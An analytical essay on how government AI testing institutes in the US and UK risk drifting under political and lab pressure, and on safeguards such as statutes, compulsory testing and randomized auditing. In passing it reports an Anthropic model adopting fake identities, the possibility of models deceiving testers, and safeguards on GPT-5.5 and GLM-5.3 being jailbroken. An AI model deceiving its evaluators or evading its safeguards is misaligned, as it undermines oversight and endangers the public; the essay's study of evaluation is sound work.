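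Pressure from companies and pressure from politicians call for different protections. Banning company money or lengthening the wait before a tester may join a lab would not have prevented anything that happened to the US center in 2026. Political pressure can also discredit honest tests. If the center published a harsh report on an Anthropic model while the administration was in dispute with the company, many readers would take it for retaliation, and a favorable report on xAI might look like a favor to Musk. Even if the testers had done the same careful work in both cases, they would have no good way to prove it.

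### What a security mandate protects and what it leaves out

One argument for a narrow mandate is that the institutes are small. The US center cannot test every model for bias, privacy, mental health effects and weapons knowledge, and if it spread its staff over all of them, it might produce no reliable results. Another argument is that access to secrets gives governments a particular advantage in security, while universities and journalists can study biased answers with an ordinary customer account.

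A security mandate also has more political support than one covering bias and speech. The TRAINS Taskforce kept growing under a president who dismantled much of his predecessor's AI policy. When Mythos appeared, officials who had rejected guardrails began signing testing agreements. Work on bias and speech lacks comparable support because the parties disagree about what a fair answer is. An institute that scored models on political fairness might have its mandate reversed after every election. The House Science Committee (2026) text for a permanent center would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which suggests that legislators find security the easiest part of the mandate to defend.

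A short list of duties is also easier to enforce. The California lawsuit failed partly because the Hatch Act's aims were so broad. If an institute has a duty to test whether AI models can help with biological weapons and its reports stop mentioning the subject, anyone can see the change.

One objection to the British institute dropping its focus on bias is that it leaves out the people bias harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" about the change. Other experts saw a move away from safety and toward national security. When an automated system wrongly rejects someone for a job, the injury is real, but it will never count as a threat to the nation. Security agencies also have ministers and budgets behind them,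 while job applicants have about as little influence over an AI institute as tomato pickers had over the University of California.

Kyle answered that other parts of the technology department would deal with bias, through programs such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to discrimination. This is better than dropping the subject, and much of the harm from biased systems depends on how an employer or a bank uses them, which a test before release would miss. But these programs lack UK AISI's relationship with the labs, so if a new model gave systematically worse medical advice to some groups of patients, outsiders would probably discover it only after release.

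The American focus on "demonstrable risks" could cover anything a good test can reveal, including a model that deceives its testers, but it could also become an excuse to ignore a danger until it has caused damage. Kyle's letter was clearer. In it, he told Parliament that some risks might come from the models themselves and that the government must not ignore them.

Narrowing the remit also makes secrecy easier to justify. Officials can find a good reason to classify almost any study of cyberattacks, but rarely one for a study of biased hiring advice. The public may then have to take the institute's most important work on trust. The NSA has a particular conflict of interest in judging this work, because it both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws is a danger to it, but also a tool it might want to keep.

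## What gets published and how drift can be measured

Outsiders cannot watch an institute test a model, so they mostly have to judge it by what it publishes. Rost, drawing on the scholar Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three parts: others can see what a body does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if it does badly. If an institute doesn't publish, outsiders can't see what it does and have little basis for the other two. A candid institute and one that defers to labs can both tell Congress that they ran 40 tests last year. The difference appears only when a result would embarrass a lab and the institute has to decide whether to release it.

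### The June 2026 halt

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the US center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of them, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. Officials meant it as a pause while agencies carried out the executive order of June 2. They worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The center could keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials objected that the executive order gave a new group work the center already did.

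Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, answered in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the two White House officials whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage the center. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and did not dispute the security reason. The letter asked only that officials allow the center to publish its research "to the extent possible", which left them to decide what was possible. A press release four days later, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), put the request more bluntly. (CAISI was the center's acronym until that autumn.)

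Budd argued mainly on grounds of competition, writing that published findings help American developers and benchmark makers and show how Chinese models compare with American ones. The letter cited two evaluations, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The strongest reason for a government tester to publish is that the public needs to know about faults in American models, but Budd did not make that argument.

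The center published again on July 17, three weeks after the letter, with an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It released a report on Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, on July 23 and one on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on September 17. NIST also lists draft guidance from the center on measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what a person could do without it. The public can comment on that draft until February 2027.

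The Associated Press therefore overstated the case when it wrote in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". But NIST's list includes no new evaluation whose main subject is an American model. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center. Budd's letter may have had no effect, though the reports published after the pause were of the kind he had praised in it.

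Cairncross's office also declined to produce key documents after the lawsuit over the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Which findings help attackers

An institute would be irresponsible to publish everything its testers learn, because some of it is dangerous. A working jailbreak prompt lets a reader skip the hard part of an attack, and a detailed account of how a model built an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) could serve as instructions. Test questions also have to stay secret.

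Publishing a verdict helps an attacker much less than publishing the method behind it. When UK AISI announced that it had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, a criminal who read the news still had to find the jailbreak, but customers, legislators and rival labs learned the fact they most needed, that the safeguards could be broken.

The US center's work after the halt shows that it can publish findings while withholding sensitive test details. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model never refused to help in ten tasks that involved developing exploits, and that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models tested. Hacking and biology were the two subjects that had worried officials in June. The center described the 30 malicious requests in its cyber safeguards test only in general terms and kept the biology questions private.

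Publishing verdicts can do harm, however, because criminals who read that a certain model will help build exploits know which model to download. This risk is greatest for a model with public weights, because the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. If officials mainly feared this harm, they should have been more cautious about publishing verdicts on GLM-5.2 than on a closed American model whose developer can fix a flaw in a few days.

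Officials could reply that silence about an open model protects nobody, since any skilled attacker can download it and find out what it can do, but a report on an unreleased American model might show a foreign government how far the developer has got. That is a good reason to delay publication until the model's release, and perhaps a few weeks longer if the lab is still fixing something, but not to withhold the report permanently. The center has not treated the abilities of American models as secret. Its GLM-5.2 report includes scores for three of them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

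| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 57.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 40.7% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 38.1% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 21.4% |

The center ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. Its published results therefore show how good Mythos Preview is at building exploits with fewer safeguards in place. Readers don't get a report focused on an American model that explains how well its safeguards withstand a determined attack.

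### What UK AISI releases and what it keeps

UK AISI has continued to publish findings that labs would rather keep private. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak is one example. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions another, a report in which the institute showed an Anthropic model taking on "multiple fake identities". The institute published it even though Anthropic helps fund its Alignment Project.

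The institute also gives away tools that outsiders can use to check some results. For its GLM-5.2 report, the US center ran ExploitBench using Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. The benchmark and the model's weights are public, so a university with enough computing power could repeat much of the test and check the center's results. In July 2026 the institute released an Engineering Playbook for evaluators, and the international network of institutes finished its first guidance on good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

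But outsiders can't learn from free software what the institute found when it used the software itself. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published an analysis of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It gave results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and cited similar internal tests from 2025, so the institute had been measuring the gap for at least six months before it published. It may have had a good reason to wait, such as wanting more than one year's data. Outsiders learned of the earlier tests only because the institute chose to cite them, and they don't know how many other tests it has never mentioned.

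### Five measures and their weaknesses

Hightower measured the land-grant colleges by counting scientist-years per subject. An institute could likewise record how many staff-months and how much computing go to each topic every year. A steady fall in work on, say, how labs oversee their own systems would be a warning. But a count by topic doesn't show who benefits, and a single year's count can't show drift, as Hightower's own count demonstrated. Counting publications is a poor substitute for counting staff time because an easy automated test can lead to six reports and a hard investigation to none.

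A second measure is who proposed each question. An institute could keep a log that attributes every project to its staff, a minister, a lab or somebody else. This measure comes closest to the cause of drift. Outsiders can sometimes work out who proposed a project, but usually they can't. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration ordered the center's first comparison of DeepSeek with American models. FedScoop describes DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published through its partnership with the center, as a tool to help government agencies judge a model's risk, but that doesn't show whose idea it was. Even a log would miss a lab's influence when a researcher proposes what the lab would like without being asked. And a lab's proposal may not be a sign of drift, because labs sometimes have the best ideas.

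The rate of unfavorable findings is easy to misread as a measure of drift. It can fall because labs have improved their models or repaired a flaw after an early warning. It can also fall by chance when an institute tests only a few models. If an institute normally finds a serious fault in half the models it tests, four clean reports in a row would happen by chance one time in 16, which is too often to justify an accusation. The rate can also miss drift. UK AISI has found major gaps in every leading model, and a rate that is always 100 percent cannot show a decline unless somebody also grades how serious the findings were and how plainly the institute described them.

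Delay between test and report is simpler to record. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and the center finished testing it on July 8 and published its report nine days later, on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). A long delay can mean that a lab is stalling, or that it is fixing a flaw before criminals read about it. Comparing the delays for favorable and critical reports on the same lab is more useful. If favorable reports took nine days and critical ones took 90, the institute would need to explain the difference, though the reason might be that critical findings need more checking.

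The last measure compares how an institute treats labs that cooperate with how it treats labs that don't. Ideally, the institute would give both groups the same tests and publish their results under the same rule. Complete equality is impossible because the institute needs a developer's help to test a closed model before release. Cooperating labs also tend to differ from the others in several ways at once, which is the main difficulty with the American record.

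### A count of the US center's evaluations

The US center had published eight evaluations of particular models by early December 2026, according to NIST's lists and individual notices. This count excludes guidelines, research on test methods and announcements of joint work with developers, some of which may contain findings about American products. NIST's list omits the report on Kimi K2 Thinking, so it may omit others.

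| Published | Model tested | Developer's country | Access agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with UK AISI | United States | Yes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, with UK AISI | United States | Yes |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | China | None known |
| November 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | China | None known |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | None known |
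| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | China | None known |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with UK AISI | China | None known |
| September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | China | None known |

Both evaluations of American models came out before "safety" was removed from the center's name in June 2025, and all six since then are of Chinese models. If the eight reports had appeared in random order, the two American ones would have had a 1 in 28 chance of coming first, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That figure is not strong statistical evidence of anything more, because the reports are not independent, and one decision about priorities could account for all six later ones.

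By June 2026 the center had gone 18 months without publishing an evaluation of an American model. The halt cannot have started this gap, though it may have blocked reports that were nearly ready.

Sorting the eight by access agreement or by nationality gives the same two groups. Each American developer had an agreement, and no Chinese developer is known to have had one. Sorting by whether the weights are public also gives these groups, since the Chinese developers published theirs (Kimi K3's were due a few days after the report) and the two American models were closed. The record therefore fits several explanations equally well. The center may be shielding its partners, following a political instruction to study China, or publishing where it needs nobody's permission.

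A report on an American model with public weights would help distinguish between these explanations. The center could download such a model without the developer's permission and would owe the developer no confidentiality. Publishing a critical assessment would be evidence against the idea that the center protects American companies in general. If it kept examining every notable Chinese open model and never an American one, lack of permission would no longer be a plausible excuse.

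Other institutes' choices give some support to the innocent explanation, which is that capable open models are easy to get and interesting to any tester, whatever its government thinks of China. On October 30, Japan's institute published an assessment that found GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code to be more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. UK AISI has tested the same family of models.

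The unpublished tests are a bigger problem than the small numbers. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five, or fewer than one in eight, though the ratio is approximate because one report can cover several models. If 30 of 40 tests had been of American models and ten of Chinese ones, the center would have published 7 percent of its American results and 30 percent of its Chinese ones. If six had been American and 34 Chinese, it would have published 33 percent and 9 percent, and the same public record would suggest favoritism in the opposite direction. The first split is more likely, given how much testing the center does with American labs, but NIST has not published the real one.

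### Are the Chinese reports fair?

At least five of the six reports on Chinese models found them behind the best American ones. NIST wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In May 2026 the center put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These unfavorable findings about foreign rivals could be a sign of bias, or they could be accurate.

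The GLM-5.2 report suggests that the center was trying to test the model accurately rather than make it look bad. The center used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and noted that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It also reproduced two of the company's own benchmark results to check that it had set up the model correctly. The report includes findings favorable to Z.ai as well. None of the publicly known attacks that the center tried hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, and the model was probably harder to hijack than other open models.

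NIST, however, announced the first DeepSeek report under the headline "CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks", and Commerce Secretary Lutnick credited the president's AI Action Plan with a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". The headline in July 2026 was just "CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2". Tone would be easy to track over time, and in this small sample it has improved.

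American labs benefit from these reports even if they never asked for them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, cited the center's assessment of the model beside their own. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Both findings may well be true, but readers can compare only the one about GLM-5.3 with a government report.

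The center's public instructions partly explain the pattern. In March 2026 its chief of staff presented five focus areas to NIST's advisers, including tracking competition with China, supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). None of the five is about telling the public what is wrong with American models. But the center's formal duties are broader. NIST's description has it lead evaluations of "U.S. and adversary" systems, so the center can't cite its mandate as a reason not to report on American ones.

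The publication record also suggests political redirection more than capture by the labs. The labs benefited from the redirection, but no public document shows a lab asking the center to withhold a result. This conclusion could change if the access agreements turned out to let labs block reports.

### A shorter count for UK AISI

This quick count includes only UK AISI's better-known tests and studies of models, because it publishes too much to cover everything. Three came out before the institute changed its name in February 2025: a test of five unnamed models in May 2024 and the two joint tests with the US center. They covered subjects such as hacking and dangerous scientific knowledge, and none was mainly about bias or other social harms.

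Eight came out afterward. Four were mainly about hacking (Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and the analysis of open models), and two were about Anthropic models behaving in ways nobody had asked for. One was about biological tools and one was about political persuasion.

This fits Ian Hogarth's claim that the institute had focused on security from the start. But better-known publications are a biased sample, because journalists write about hacking more readily than about how chatbots affect lonely people. A proper count would include everything on the institute's website, with two people sorting it separately and comparing results. It would still miss whatever the institute shared only with agencies and companies.

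Unlike the American sample, the British one allows a comparison between partner labs and other developers. In 2026 UK AISI published critical findings about OpenAI and Anthropic, which give it access, and about Chinese developers that have no known agreement with it. These few cases don't prove equal treatment, but an institute that was protecting its partners would probably not have published the findings about OpenAI and Anthropic.

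### Telling drift from a response to new risks

A change in what an institute studies is easier to justify if the danger changed first, as it did before UK AISI's turn toward hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do to a well-run company. Even so, any sensible institute would have moved people to this subject.

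The evidence about a risk should also come from somebody who doesn't gain from the change. Anthropic has a commercial interest when it warns that a Chinese competitor's models have weak safeguards. The warning is more credible because the American, British and Japanese institutes have all found that these models are getting better at hacking, though none of those governments is neutral about China either.

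If the new danger is hacking ability, an institute should apply that concern to every developer whose models have it. The US center's public record does badly here. Better Chinese models are a good reason to publish more about China, but they don't explain why the center has published nothing devoted to American models, which scored up to nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2 on its own exploit benchmark. Safeguards on the closed models reduce the danger, and the center may be telling other agencies everything it finds, but neither point explains why the public should hear a verdict on one group's safeguards and not on the other's. The new danger also doesn't explain why the run of reports on Chinese models began in September 2025, ten months before the center found a Chinese model that could complete the simulated attack.

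Observers can also look at what the institute gave up and whether it explained the choice. Peter Kyle said why UK AISI would no longer focus on bias, so critics could dispute his reason. The US center has not explained why it stopped publishing evaluations of American models in the year and a half before the halt. It may have had a good reason, such as labs sharing more with a tester that doesn't publish its findings. If so, it could say so without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

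## Safeguards and what each one would fix

Each safeguard deals with one cause of drift and does little about the others. For example, a statute can stop a minister from changing an institute's purpose in a press release, but it won't affect a tester who hopes for a job at a lab. Economists have tested one reform, changing who chooses and pays the inspector, in a large randomized experiment, while the case for the rest depends on history or argument.

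### A purpose written in law

If a statute listed the duties of the US center or UK AISI, the government would have to ask legislators to change the law before it could drop a duty. The failures of the family-farm clause and the Hatch Act lawsuit suggest that the statute would have to be specific and enforceable. It could list the dangers an institute must test for and let an outside auditor inspect the institute's files and report to legislators if the testing stopped.

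The United States is some way from passing such a law. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

Companies can also influence the statute. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft suggested that government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic was entitled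 to propose a law, but if Congress enacted a threshold like this, it would bind every later director of a testing body, and a company that got the wording it wanted would not need to influence the testers.

### Compulsory access

Three federal bills would make testing compulsory, and one state already requires it. The table's federal entries come mainly from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its state entries come from Kalkar and colleagues, who study licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations.

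| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Is testing compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; revised text released in November | Independent verification organizations | Yes, for the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Yes; no release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the labs | Yes, before internal or public use |
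| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Private organizations that the state designates | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Private auditors | Yes, every year from 2028 |

All three federal bills would also let the government block a dangerous AI model. In the bargaining model, this would give a company a lot to lose by refusing. The Illinois audit would need a stiff penalty to have the same effect.

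A legal right to information doesn't guarantee that the information arrives. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general examined an automated system for unemployment benefits. The benefits agency depended on an outside contractor for the data and failed to supply it completely or on time, which hampered later audits. They therefore want testers to record what they need before they start, and an arbitrator to settle disputes about access. They would also let a tester report that the evidence was insufficient. This is useful because a lab that withheld its training records would get a public finding to that effect instead of a vaguely favorable report.

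The main objection to compulsory testing is that it entrenches large firms, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. The sponsors of FRONTIER tried to address this with size thresholds. The July version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) adds that later modifications count toward that total. These developers must report on their models and on incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, only those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must have a yearly independent audit. A supporter quoted in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER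 Act* said that this would let smaller innovators focus on new technology.

The thresholds answer most of the objection. A company just over the spending threshold spends about $333 million a year on AI, so an audit that cost it $3 million, including its own staff's time, would add just under 1 percent. Delay is harder to fix. Under MONITOR's licensing system, a two-month wait for approval would hurt a company with a single model far more than one with ten products on sale. A fixed deadline for decisions would help, though it would also put pressure on the testers.

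Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the current pace, companies could release many models before the evaluators were ready to start work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, plants shopped around for lenient auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

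Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for the new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
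2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

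Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
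| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

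About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of that difference, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Accurate reports changed behavior where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

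Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They introduced the four parts as a package, so they could not separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped just when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. They thought some parts would probably fail alone. An auditor who gets higher pay but no checks can keep the money. If auditors face checks but still need plants to hire them, they gain from a reputation for leniency.

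The regulator kept part of the system. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat has required random assignment since 2015. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work, according to its *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### What carries over to AI testing

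Private AI auditing is heading toward the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If each developer picks and pays its own, auditors will compete for the same few clients. Certification won't solve this, since Gujarat's regulator certified its auditors too. This is a serious weakness in California's SB 813, which sets up state designation for verification organizations but doesn't require any lab to use one. A lab that wants an evaluation could presumably choose the most lenient organization on the list.

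Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a large gap between two readings taken days apart usually means that one of them is wrong. But two honest AI testers can disagree by chance. If a model completes an attack in 2 percent of attempts and two testers make ten attempts each, there is about a 30 percent chance that only one of them will see a success. Paying testers for agreement would therefore partly reward luck. A fairer back-check would rerun the original test with many more attempts, or read the logs to see whether the first tester skipped anything.

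The supply of testers is also small. The Gujarat sample had 42 audit firms working in the first year, but only a handful of organizations can test a frontier model well, and they need time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year where an auditor has to learn a complex client's books. A lab could keep an assigned tester for three years and then get a new one, with no say in the choice.

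Two details of the experiment also limit what it can show about AI. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the study did not test whether a pool funded by industry fees would stay independent of the industry as a whole. About 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year under either set of rules, although the regulator could close them for it. Compulsory testing therefore also needs someone to check for missing reports and act on them.

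Unlike the firms audited in Gujarat, labs don't choose the government institutes that test them or, as far as the public record shows, pay for their verdicts. Random assignment would therefore add little, but back-checks could help a lot. UK AISI could repeat a random fifth of the US center's tests, and the center could do the same for UK AISI. They have tested models together before and share testing software, but the labs would have to give both bodies access to the same models. A drifting institute would then know that another government might soon publish a different result.

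### Private verifiers and their money

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the most developed plan for pooled fees and assigned testers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies and decide which auditor examines which company. This would remove a lab's power to reward a lenient auditor with more work. The federation published the plan in September 2026 as a proposal to Congress.

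Its main weakness is that companies would choose whether to pay the fees. A lab that expected a bad audit could stay out, much as a tractor maker might have avoided Nebraska's engineers if it could have sold tractors there without a test. The scheme would work better alongside a law like Illinois's SB 315, which requires an audit but doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify. Illinois wants auditors to be "financially independent" of the labs, which would rule out an auditor that depended on a lab for a third of its income. An auditor paid from a common pool would plainly meet that description.

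A flat fee would also take a larger share of smaller companies' budgets. A fee of $5 million a year is about 0.03 percent of the budget of a lab that spends $15 billion, but 1.4 percent for one that spends $350 million. If each paid 0.05 percent of its spending instead, the large lab would pay $7.5 million and the small one $175,000. However, the pool would then get nearly all its money from two or three labs, which could lobby together for a smaller pool even though they would have no say over individual audits.

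Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate who pays from who evaluates. In their design, an administrator runs a fund for verification organizations and holds part of it in a protected reserve. When a company disputes a technical finding, the administrator picks another organization to review it and pays for the review from the reserve. This gives companies a fair appeal, but appeals alone would correct only mistakes that hurt the company, because a company has no reason to contest a mistaken finding that its safeguards work. The reserve could also pay for random back-checks, which catch lenient findings too.

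Critics point out that labs can capture private verifiers too. Kalkar and colleagues note that Anthropic joined with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, so a lab has helped create a business that may evaluate labs. They also warn of a "monoculture", because qualified evaluators often share social circles and ideas about risk with lab employees. Assigning verifiers to labs and pooling fees would not change those shared ties and ideas.

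The Great American AI Act, an early federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have made lenient verifiers harder to discipline by protecting licensed verifiers from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because a small nonprofit could not survive a suit from a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the draft's protection could also cover a careless verifier whose report missed an obvious danger. It would be better to protect verifiers only from suits by the companies they test, so that people they fail to warn could still sue them.

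A government institute could be most useful in such a system by checking the assessors' work. Suppose five labs each need two assessments a year, as the largest developers would under the July version of FRONTIER, and the US center repeats half of them. If each repeat uses $500,000 worth of computing, the total would be $2.5 million a year, which even a small center might be able to afford. The center would still need staff who could run the tests themselves, because if it only read other people's reports, it would gradually lose the ability to tell good reports from bad ones.

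### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The best-known American attempt to separate safety from promotion was in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. By the early 1970s, critics accused the commission of neglecting safety. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the government's own researchers questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as the commission's rules assumed.

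Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and research and promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department. This ended a direct conflict of interest, because regulators who delayed a reactor were no longer undermining part of their own agency's mission.

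The split changed the regulators' official purpose faster than it changed their habits. The old commission's regulatory staff moved to the NRC, and William Anders, one of the old commissioners, became its first chairman. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated and concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced how the NRC regulated. In 1987 a congressional subcommittee was still complaining that the NRC was too close to the industry.

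Other critics thought the split had gone too far. An agency that is held responsible for accidents but gets no credit for electricity has a reason to be too cautious, and supporters of nuclear power have long blamed the NRC for slow and expensive licensing. In 2024, fifty years after the split, Congress restored part of the promotional purpose in an open vote, telling the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

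The same critics would ask how distance from companies affects what a tester knows. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in much the same way as the one at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The NRC knew about the first incident but did not make sure that other operators learned from it. It used what it knew poorly, and closer ties to the industry would not obviously have helped. The 1974 act had also given the NRC its own research office, and the NRC later stationed inspectors permanently at reactors. It paid them itself and for decades limited how long each could stay at one site.

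The SAFE bill would do something similar by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn from engineers every day without depending on the company for a salary or access. They would still make friends there, so the bill would benefit from a limit like the NRC's on time at one site.

The three federal bills do worse on separation. Each would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. If the US center became the regulator while still serving as industry's point of contact and resisting foreign rules, Congress would recreate the arrangement it abolished in 1974. Moving those two duties to the department's export promotion bureau would be an easy first step. Britain could remove a similar conflict by moving UK AISI out of the technology department.

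Since 1990 the law has required the NRC to recover most of its costs through compulsory fees on the companies it licenses. No single reactor owner can cut off the money, which protects the inspectors from individual companies. But the owners share an interest in a cheaper regulator, and in 2019 Congress capped the yearly fee for power reactors.

### Leaders whom politicians can dismiss

Legislators could reduce turnover at the top of the US center by giving the director a fixed term and allowing dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. The current drafts do not include these protections. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft incorporates a bill under which the commerce secretary would appoint the center's director. The draft would make the center permanent but would not protect its director from dismissal.

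Even strong legal protection against dismissal can fail. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, and by law a president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and Hanson said it was without cause. The Federation of American Scientists says the Supreme Court has since further constrained agencies' independence in *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Federation expects neutral technical oversight by independent agencies to erode, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the testing.

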